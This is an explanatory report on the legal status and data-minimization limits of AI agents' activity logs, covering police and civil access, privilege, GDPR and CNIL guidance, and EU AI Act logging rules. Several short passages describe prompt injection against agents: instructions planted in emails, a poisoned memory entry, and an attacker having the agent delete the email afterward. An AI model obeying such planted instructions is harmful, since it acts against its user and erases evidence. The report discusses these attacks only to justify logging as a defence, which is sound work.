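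That comparison is not a ruling on AI logs. In May 2026, shortly before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether people can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. Agent logs may also be harder to protect than chatbot histories. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who warned that layers of agents and plug-ins could weaken a user's privacy claim, because many companies may have access to the data. Dana's errand involved an email service, a clinic's booking form and a payment company. But the argument fits poorly with *Chatrie*, because she exposed her data to those companies only by using the agent.

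### What the Stored Communications Act requires

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect messages held by a computer operator. The Act covers electronic communication services, such as email providers, and remote computing services, such as cloud storage. It generally bars them from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, and it sets out the legal process the government must use to compel disclosure.

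| What police want | Example from Dana's assistant | What they normally need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic account details | Her name, session times and the card that pays for her subscription | A subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval |
| Other metadata | The tools the agent called | A court order based on specific facts |
| Content | Her instruction, the three emails, the reasoning trace | A warrant, which requires probable cause |

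The Act's wording gives weaker protection than the last row suggests, because it lets the government use a subpoena for communications that a provider has stored for more than 180 days (McCutcheon, 2024). A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, and technology companies have commonly insisted on one since. The second row is also uncertain, because police in *Carpenter* had used a court order under the Act and the justices found that it was not enough for such revealing metadata. A list of tool calls that included a medical booking service might raise the same problem.

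It is also unclear whether the Act covers conversations with an AI. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that it does in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. She writes that courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though there is no human at the other end. She adds that courts have also counted search queries as content, and that a prompt is much like a query. A federal agent also cited the Act when applying for a warrant for ChatGPT data, though she concedes that he may have reused text from an earlier application.

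The Act's section on remote computing services protects content only if the provider has no authority to access it for purposes beyond storage and processing. A company that trains models on its customers' chats may not meet that condition. The Act's ban on disclosure applies to services offered "to the public", in the wording reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, so it probably doesn't cover an employer that runs an assistant only for its own staff.

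On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Act to try to keep sealed the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The judge did not rule that the Act can never apply, but after this decision users cannot safely rely on it.

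The uncertainty matters most in civil cases. As Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains, providers covered by the Act generally may not disclose the contents of communications, and courts have generally found no exception for civil subpoenas. If an AI company falls outside the Act, someone suing Dana could ask the company for her log. Her sister's email would then be better protected in Dana's mailbox than in the log, which contains a copy. OpenAI (2026) says it will produce data in civil cases only as the law permits, and will notify users first where that is possible and appropriate.

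### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's output for copies of their work. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that they also worried about losing evidence, because people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were likely to delete the conversation.

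On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Until then, OpenAI had normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Now it had to keep them in separate storage, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers with zero data retention contracts.

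OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms", but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its objections in June. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* describes him as unmoved by the privacy argument because OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. On October 9, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

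For more than four months, OpenAI kept conversations that users had deleted, even though nearly all of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A court order can override a company's promise to delete data, and a short retention period offers no protection while such an order is in force. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

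The second dispute was over whether OpenAI had to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which again excluded business and education customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)). OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers wanted the whole sample. They said they needed it to find out whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and to answer OpenAI's accusation that they had "hacked" the chatbot to manufacture evidence.

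Wang sided with the publishers on November 7, 2025, and ordered OpenAI to produce the conversations in full (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). OpenAI complained that the demand "breaks with common-sense security practices", according to Reuters' *OpenAI loses fight to keep ChatGPT logs secret in copyright case* (2025). Wang replied that OpenAI had not shown why its own "exhaustive de-identification" and the existing court orders were inadequate, as Law360 reports. One of those orders was a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it. On December 2, she refused to reconsider her ruling.

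Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026, and rejected the claim that producing the logs would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Another New York judge later summarized Stein's ruling as finding that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to the company. The copyright case was still pending in November 2026.

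The publishers had good reason to refuse OpenAI's search, because whoever chooses the search terms also decides which logs the other side won't see. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. A random sample is a fair solution, and it exposes fewer people than the full archive.

Wang's confidence in de-identification seems less justified, because researchers have often traced people from text that didn't name them. Even if someone could trace only one in a thousand of the 20 million conversations, that would be 20,000. The users' privacy therefore depends largely on the protective order and on the publishers' lawyers and experts obeying it.

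### What have police asked for?

Police often get AI conversations without asking the company. In a vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, a suspect gave officers the passcode to a phone, and they found questions to ChatGPT on it about the consequences of smashing windshields. Prosecutors in an arson case over the Palisades Fire in California have also quoted the defendant's exchanges with ChatGPT.

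Police have served warrants on AI companies too. The FBI obtained a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, through a warrant that remains sealed. In another case, federal agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. A September 2025 warrant required OpenAI to identify the user who had sent that prompt and to provide session histories and internet addresses for the month.

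That request targeted one person, but Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from a prompt can probably find every account that sent a similar one. A reverse search of agents' logs could reveal even more. Police might ask for the names of everyone whose assistant booked a neurologist in a certain week, and Dana would be on the list. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are unconstitutional "general" warrants. *Chatrie* did not settle whether they are, and the Congressional Research Service knew of no binding federal decision on reverse searches of chatbots.

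Companies can partly limit what courts and police obtain by changing how they store data. According to Pfefferkorn, geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, before Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply with them. Disclosure policies help less than storage changes because a company can change its policy and a court can override it. OpenAI (2026) discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and it requires a warrant or equivalent for content. xAI's policy is vaguer and lists a subpoena as one possible basis for disclosure.

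The table gives the number of government requests in reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, with the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Company and period | Requests for account data only | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
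| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, though they remain rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, which affected 84 accounts, and for one of the 10 emergency requests. These figures exclude national security demands, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges (0–249 for OpenAI in that period). They also exclude the copyright case, in which one civil order covered 20 million conversations.

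Anthropic also reports seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. Under the Stored Communications Act, police can have a provider save a user's data for 90 days, without disclosing it, while they seek a warrant. Police in *Mobley* had the same chance to wait for a warrant because the recorder was locked.

### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

A warrant or court order lets someone read a log, but a privilege can keep the log's contents out of a case. Attorney-client privilege, for example, protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice.

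In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that no privilege covered about 31 documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude to write reports about his possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home with a warrant.

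Rakoff's main reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Finally, Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, although Rakoff thought this point was harder to decide. The result might have been different if Heppner's lawyer had told him to use Claude.

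Rakoff also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared by or for a lawyer in anticipation of a lawsuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts this with a Michigan civil case where a federal court protected a self-represented litigant's use of ChatGPT. The two results can be reconciled, because a litigant without a lawyer has to do the preparation a lawyer would otherwise do.

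Rakoff's point about confidentiality is less convincing since *Chatrie*, in which the justices refused to treat people as giving up their privacy by using an ordinary service on a company's terms. But *Chatrie* involved a different rule, about when police have conducted a search. In *Heppner*, police already had a warrant and the dispute was about privilege.

Rakoff wrote in a footnote that if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into Claude, he gave up the privilege by sharing it. Heppner chose what to type, but an assistant searching Dana's inbox for a referral might open a letter from her lawyer that she never meant to share. No court seems to have decided whether that would count as giving up the privilege.

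### Has an agent's log decided a case?

These disputes concerned chats and account data, and none depended on an agent's activity log. A trial court may have decided a case that did, with little notice. The closest recent example is *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas. A court order required Alan Tillman, who represented himself, to certify certain safeguards before submitting Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Tillman instead gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder containing the files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive.

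Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on December 2, 2026, that giving the agent access was the same as submitting the files. The reported facts came from Tillman's deposition and emails, in which he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report. If he had denied it, the agent's log would have been the obvious place to check. Tillman also said he could delete his own copies but could not certify what remained in the provider's systems.

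A federal judge ruled that an expert witness's team had to disclose the AI prompts it had used to choose which documents she would review. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Rulings like this give companies a reason to log more of what their agents do, but opponents in other lawsuits can then ask for those logs.

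### Should the law give AI conversations special protection?

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege", comparing talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The comparison has some merit, because people now ask chatbots questions they once would have kept for a professional. Those who can't afford a professional are harmed most without such a privilege. According to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), The Washington Post found a growing number of Americans whose private AI conversations had become public in court. That publicity could lead people to censor themselves more.

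The legal scholar Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, replies that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them, whereas a chatbot has no such duties. This explains why existing privileges don't cover AI, but it is a weaker objection to creating a new privilege, since Congress could impose duties of confidentiality on AI companies in exchange for it.

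A more serious objection is that a privilege could hide evidence of harm. For example, survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence, and what ChatGPT told the shooter is central to their case. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another, and Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. Corley ordered the release of the conversations on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. A broad privilege might have kept all of the conversations from the plaintiffs.

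AI companies are also poorly placed to protect such a privilege, because they benefit from it when their own product is on trial. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument, in a different case, that a user had agreed to terms allowing it to disclose her prompts to third parties. OpenAI was defending its own disclosures in that case, whereas it defended users' privacy against the Times. Any privilege should therefore belong to the user, and a company should not be able to invoke it to protect itself. It would also need an exception for people who use an AI to plan a crime, as attorney-client privilege already has for clients who seek a lawyer's help with one.

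Even a privilege designed that way would suit agents badly, because it protects what people say in confidence, while much of an agent's log records what the agent did to others. If Dana's assistant cancels another patient's appointment, that patient should be able to get the record whether or not Dana agrees. A firm warrant requirement for police, and narrow court orders for everyone else, would protect Dana's medical details without hiding the cancellation.

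Those orders would still need to protect people who, like Dana's sister, would have no chance to assert a privacy interest. Corley unsealed the conversations partly because no person or public body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in them.

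## What does data minimization require of a log?

Courts and police can only obtain logs that a company still has. Data minimization, the rule that a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, limits how much there is to obtain. A company may still keep logs, but it has to be able to justify each part of them, including the parts about people like Dana's sister, who never used the assistant.

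### The European rule

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the doctrine in three parts of Article 5(1).

- Point (b), purpose limitation: a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not reuse it in a way that is incompatible with them.
- Point (c), data minimization: the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.
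- Point (e), storage limitation: the company may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

A company therefore has to decide what a log is for before it decides what goes in it. "Improving our services" would justify logging almost anything in Dana's inbox, while "finding out why the assistant paid the wrong account" would justify much less. Under Article 5(2), the company must also be able to show that it complies, so Dana doesn't have to prove that an entry was unnecessary. The GDPR exempts her personal use of the assistant, but not the company that supplies it.

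The EU Court of Justice applied these rules to something close to a debugging log in *Digi* (2022). After a server fault in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customers' data into a test database and forgot to delete it. About eighteen months later, an ethical hacker accessed data on some 322,000 people in that database. The court held that copying data to test a system and fix errors can be compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected it, but that the company can't keep the copy once it has finished the tests and repairs. Full logging that an engineer forgets to switch off likewise leaves a company holding data it no longer needs.

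Health data have extra protection under Article 9, which bans their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that health data include what customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online, even if the medicines need no prescription. A booking with a neurologist would very likely count too. Dana could consent to a log of her own booking, but not on her sister's behalf.

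### Stricter and looser American versions

Many American states have a weaker rule. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed. A company can therefore collect more data by listing more purposes in its privacy notice, although it needs consent for sensitive data.

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a company's collection, use and retention of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Under the state's regulations, meeting this standard depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect, the minimum data needed, the possible harm to consumers and any safeguards. The company must also disclose how long it will keep each category of data, or how it will decide.

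Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026, lets companies collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested, regardless of the purposes listed in their privacy notice. For sensitive data, including health data, the standard is "strictly necessary".

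Suppose Dana's assistant orders a lamp, and the company wants to keep the full log to develop other products. In Virginia, the company could justify this by disclosing the purpose. In California, it would also have to argue that Dana would expect that use. In Maryland, it would struggle to justify keeping the full log, because the data must be tied to what Dana requested, which was only a lamp. Maryland's wording also requires the request to come from the person the data describe, so Dana's order would not cover data about her sister.

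Maryland has exceptions for handling security incidents and fixing technical errors, so a company could still defend a limited fault log. The Act also excludes people acting as employees, whereas California's law covers them. If Dana's employer in Baltimore supplied her assistant, Maryland's stricter law wouldn't help her.

### Necessity comes before proportionality

European courts and regulators usually assess an intrusion on privacy in a fixed order. For an entry in a log, the questions would be:

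1. What is the purpose, and is it legitimate?
2. Does the entry help to achieve it?
3. Would a less intrusive record do the job as well? If so, the fuller entry is not necessary and the assessment stops there.
4. If nothing less would do, is the benefit worth the intrusion?

A company can't skip the third question by stressing how important safety is. If the clinic's booking number is enough to prove that the appointment exists, the log shouldn't include the receptionist's direct line, however serious the incident under investigation. An entry can be necessary and still fail the fourth question. For example, explaining a mistake about a restaurant booking might require keeping every email the agent opened for five years, and most people would rather leave the mistake unexplained.

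### What the Court of Justice decided about telecom records

In 2006 the EU required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between 6 and 24 months. The law covered this metadata but not what people said. It led to a series of rulings on how much data a state can require companies to keep in case someone needs it later.

| Ruling | What the court rejected | What it allowed or left open |
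| --- | --- | --- |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | The 2006 law, which covered practically everyone | A narrower law with clear limits on the data, the retention period and access |
| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | National laws that made companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime | Targeted retention to fight serious crime, with access normally subject to prior approval by a court or independent body |
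| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | General retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime | General retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security; targeted retention; freezing data after an event; keeping IP addresses, which identify internet connections, for a limited time |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Keeping IP addresses in a way that lets someone combine them with other data and draw precise conclusions about private lives | General retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, if companies store them strictly apart from other data |

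In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the judges accepted that the records were useful against serious crime but struck down the law because it went further than necessary. It applied to people with no connection to any crime, gave no objective test for who could see the data, and didn't set retention periods according to how useful each kind of data was.

The later rulings distinguish keeping everyone's records in advance from two narrower methods. In targeted retention, the state orders companies to keep records only for particular people or places it has a reason to choose. In a freeze, which the court calls expedited retention, a crime or threat has come to light and companies preserve data they already have. A freeze can cover people other than suspects, such as the victim, but it can't recover data a company has already deleted.

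A short retention period doesn't make blanket collection lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten.

The 2024 ruling is the most useful for someone designing a log, because the result depended on how companies stored the data. An IP address reveals little if nobody can link it to a list of the sites a person visited. Similarly, agent metadata such as a list of tool calls is fairly harmless when stored under a random session number, but much more revealing when stored with Dana's name and inbox.

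### Why these rulings apply only by analogy

In all these cases, the judges applied the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications and its Charter of Fundamental Rights to laws that made companies keep records for the authorities. Google keeps its log of Dana's errand so it can find faults, not because a state ordered it to, and its duties come mainly from the GDPR. Dana also chose the assistant, may benefit from the log, and can't be arrested by the company that reads it.

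In another respect, the analogy understates the problem, because the telecom laws excluded content, while Dana's log holds three whole emails. The judges in *Digital Rights Ireland* relied on that exclusion when they found that the 2006 law had not destroyed the core of the right to privacy.

The court has since applied similar reasoning to a private company. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), it held that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. Finding faults is a much better reason to keep data than advertising, but a company that kept every kind of agent data indefinitely would be making the same mistake. Where a law such as the EU's AI Act requires logs, the telecom rulings are a closer comparison, because the state is ordering the retention.

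### What regulators advise

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, has published the most concrete advice on logs. Its non-binding *Recommandation relative à la journalisation* (2021) covers records of what authorised users do inside a system that holds personal data, such as which nurse opened which patient's file. CNIL recommends recording who acted, when, the type of operation and a reference to the data involved, without copying the data into the log. It also recommends keeping the log apart from the main system, giving access only to people who strictly need it, and signing and timestamping each entry when it is created.

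For most systems, CNIL recommends keeping these logs for six months to a year. It considers that long enough to detect intrusions in most cases, and a larger store would attract attackers and misuse. Where staff often abuse their access and could do serious harm, a company can justify up to three years in the most common cases. The time prosecutors have to bring charges can't justify a retention period alone. If the main system deletes its data within six months, the log shouldn't keep a copy for longer.

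That last point is a problem for agents, because if Dana deletes her sister's email, the assistant's log may still contain it. The advice also assumes that a log describes the use of data stored elsewhere, but an agent's log often contains the data itself. CNIL's retention period of six months to a year is therefore a reasonable guide to how long to keep an agent's metadata, but a poor reason to keep the content that long.

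A closer model is a web filter that an employer uses to block dangerous sites. Like an agent's runtime, the filter has access to nearly everything a person does through it. CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) permits a log with the user's identity and IP address, the time, the type of site, all or part of the web address, and whether the filter allowed the visit. CNIL warns that a full web address can contain personal data. It says the employer shouldn't keep the content of encrypted traffic unless the filter detects malicious code. It also says the employer should list sites, such as banks, health sites and public services, that the filter decrypts only if they present a specific risk.

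An agent's developer could copy that list. The agent could then use a clinic's site while its log recorded only the visit, the booking and the result. But a fake clinic might also qualify as a health site, and the gap in the log would then help a fraudster. Employers have less reason to worry about this because their filter, unlike an agent, doesn't act on what it reads.

In a draft recommendation, CNIL (2026) also warns about tools that record how visitors move through a website so that its owner can replay their sessions. It says the tools' range of features may encourage site owners to collect more about visitors. Agent developers are similarly tempted, since a full transcript is often easier to save than a selective one.

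In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says that logs allow audits and deter abuse but can turn into "hyper-surveillance" of users. AEPD is particularly concerned about a language model that serves many tasks, because its log can collect prompts from all of them. It recommends that a shared model store only the source and type of each request. The content can go in a separate log for each task, under that task's own rules.

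The AEPD also applies minimization to each step. For example, a program that checks an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the program that sends the email needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text. The guidance is for organisations and leaves out household use, so it would cover an assistant at Dana's workplace more clearly than one she runs at home.

In July 2026, CNIL and France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum), a government advisory body, published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. The note restates the three principles of Article 5 and explains why agents make them harder to apply. An agent does many kinds of tasks, so its purpose is hard to define. It can read emails, browsing history and files even when it isn't clear that it needs them all. It may also store copies in several memories, which makes it hard to know when all the data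 have been deleted. In *Agentic AI*, an article for CNIL's innovation lab, Darous (2026) adds that saved histories and memories make it easier to build detailed profiles of users.

CNIL and CIANum want users to be able to reconstruct each task, including the personal data used, the agents and outside services involved, and the order of events. They also suggest small, separate memories whose contents expire automatically. These two requests are in tension, and the note doesn't say how long to keep the trace of a task. But a trace can identify the data used without copying them, as CNIL has advised before. For example, the log could show Dana that the assistant opened her sister's email without storing a second copy of it.

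Drawing on the Spanish guidance, the law firm Osborne Clarke says that an organisation that can't reconstruct where data went will have trouble showing that it used only what was necessary. So an organisation needs some logging to prove that it practises minimization. This is a much stronger reason to keep a record of sources and destinations than to keep a full transcript.

The ICO, the UK regulator, presents its report on agents as early thoughts. Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI key takeaways for organisations* advises companies to restrict what agents can reach, and notes that activity logs may help with transparency. Restricting access first is sensible because data an agent never opens can't end up in its log.

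### The clinic booking, field by field

The table applies the tests to the eleven entries in Dana's log. The log's purpose is to let her check what the assistant did and let the company investigate if something goes wrong. The retention periods are a judgement and assume that nobody reports a problem. Thirty days gives Dana a reasonable chance of noticing a wrong payment, and six months is the shortest period in CNIL's range.

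| | Entry | What it is for | Would less do? | When it should go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Background loaded | Shows which instructions and saved facts the agent had | Yes: version numbers for the instructions and for Dana's saved profile | Six months |
| 2 | Instruction | Shows what Dana authorised | No: a summary could hide an ambiguity | A month after the appointment |
| 3 | Email search | Shows how widely the agent looked | No: it is only two words | 30 days |
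| 4 | Three emails | May contain a planted instruction, or something the agent misread | Partly: message numbers would do while the originals remain in the mailbox | Text after 30 days, message numbers after six months |
| 5 | Reasoning trace | Suggests why the agent acted | No: a summary could leave out the evidence | 30 days |
| 6 | Clinic's web page | Shows whether the page misled the agent | Yes: only the version that the model received, text or image | 30 days |
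| 7 | Booking form | Shows what the agent sent in Dana's name | Yes: a profile reference can replace her birth date and insurer if they match | A month after the appointment |
| 8 | Confirmation | Shows what the clinic accepted | Yes: the booking number, clinic, doctor and time, without the receptionist's details | A month after the appointment |
| 9 | Payment call | Shows whom the agent paid and how much | No: a code already replaces the card number | When Dana can no longer dispute the payment |
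| 10 | Receipt | Shows that the payment went through | Yes: the receipt number and status | With entry 9 |
| 11 | Reply to Dana | Shows what the agent told her | Yes, if her chat history already holds a copy | A month after the appointment |

The company can remove some of the text without making the log less useful to an investigator. It can leave out the receptionist's direct line and record Dana's birth date once, rather than in both entry 1 and entry 7. It can also store one copy of each email and refer to it, rather than keep a full copy of every request to the model.

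A reference works only if the original still exists. Dana's emails will probably stay in her mailbox, but the clinic could change its web page tomorrow, so the log needs its own copy of the page. A fraudster who planted an instruction in an email might also get the agent to delete that email afterwards. This is the best reason to keep the text of entry 4 for a short time, with a digital fingerprint that can later show whether an email in the mailbox is the one the agent read.

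The sister's message is the hardest case. It wasn't relevant to the booking, but the company can't be sure of that without analysing it, and the reasoning trace in entry 5 refers to it. Even if keeping it for 30 days is necessary and proportionate, the company still needs a lawful exception under Article 9 for her health data, and it isn't clear which one would fit. The assistant could avoid most of the problem with a narrower search, first reading only the senders and subject lines and then opening the referral letter. Dana might occasionally have to tell it which email she meant.

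A fixed number of days would be a poor retention rule for entries 2, 7, 8 and 11, because neurologists often have long waiting lists and Dana may not discover a wrong date until she arrives at the clinic. Those entries mostly describe her own request and what the agent did about it, so keeping them until a month after the visit is easier to justify than keeping her inbox that long.

### What if nobody knows which entry will matter?

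The main objection to data minimization is that it requires a company to know which log entries it will need, and nobody can predict which ones will explain a new kind of failure. Before anyone had heard of prompt injection, an engineer might have chosen the text of incoming emails as the first thing to delete. AEPD itself describes how agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict from their parts. A small change in an outside service can also send the same request down a different path, so running the task again may not reproduce the error, and the log may be the only evidence of it.

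The law partly accepts this argument. Investigating unexpected failures is a specific enough purpose, and the GDPR doesn't require a company to predict which sentence in a log will explain a failure. CNIL allows longer retention when a company needs to analyse an attack that it could recognise only after learning more about the threat. But the company has to document precise reasons for the longer period and can't make it the default.

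The objection would also let a company keep every log entry forever, since any entry might turn out to be useful. The Court of Justice refused to let states keep everyone's phone records, even though police can't know in advance which one will help solve a murder. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, keeping large amounts of data "just in case" can conflict with both purpose limitation and minimization.

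People can know that something happened without knowing why. A car's event data recorder saves the same measurements whatever caused the crash. Similarly, a company can hold full content briefly and preserve it when somebody reports harm. Designers can loosen the limits when evidence shows they are too tight, as NHTSA did with its five-second limit.

A sample of full logs may be enough to find failures that affect many users. Suppose an assistant runs a million errands a day and a new fault affects one in 10,000, or 100 errands a day. If the company keeps full logs for a random 1% of errands, it will record about one faulty errand a day, or 30 in a month. But if the fault only ever affects three errands, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 3%. The sample would still include the emails of people like Dana's sister. Test runs with invented inboxes avoid that, though they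 will miss faults that appear only in real use.

None of these replies fully covers harm that stays hidden for months. Anthropic found its January incident in August, long after a 30-day limit would have removed the transcripts. That incident happened in a security test that involved no customer's inbox, so the company could justify keeping the full record much longer than Dana's. For ordinary users, some slow failures will remain unexplained. A company can reduce their number by keeping small facts that help explain a failure for longer than the text around them. If an attacker planted a false "preferred clinic" in the assistant's memory months earlier, the investigator mainly needs to know which message put it there. The company can keep that message's number without keeping the rest of the inbox.

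## What must be logged now, and how long do companies keep it?

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep some agents' logs for at least six months, but the rule doesn't take effect until December 2027 and may never apply to an assistant like Dana's. For now, how long her log is kept depends mainly on the companies' own terms.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act puts most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems and sell them under their own name, and on deployers, which use the systems in their work. Dana is neither, because the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use a system for personal purposes. The Act's rules on logs and incident reports apply only to "high-risk" systems.

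Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify when a system may become dangerous or change substantially, help the provider monitor it after release, or help the deployer monitor it in use.

Under Article 19, the provider must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, and the six-month minimum applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial law already requires.

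Article 73 covers serious incidents: deaths, serious injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Dana's stolen $80 would not count. The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

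The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 does not separately require the provider to stop deleting logs, so their preservation depends on the six-month rule or the company's own caution. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on these reports by August 2, 2025. It released a draft and a reporting template that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

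### Which agents are high-risk?

According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for AI systems apply to agents, although agents aren't a separate category. An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The list includes filtering job applications but not booking a neurologist, even though the log of that booking contains more sensitive information than many job applications do.

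General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, because the same product can book a doctor's appointment or rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them.

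The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more responsibility on the user. It argues that someone who uses ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for a high-risk task determines the tool's purpose and may take on a provider's duties. Under the Act, an employer that turns an ordinary assistant into a hiring tool can indeed become the provider of a high-risk system. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the Commission's reading seems closer to the text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question.

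According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines, having a person approve each decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because human oversight is a requirement for systems in that category. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reads the guidelines as treating agents that jointly influence a listed decision as one system. If one agent extracts facts from applications and another ranks the applicants, both would need logs.

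### When do the duties start?

The logging rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

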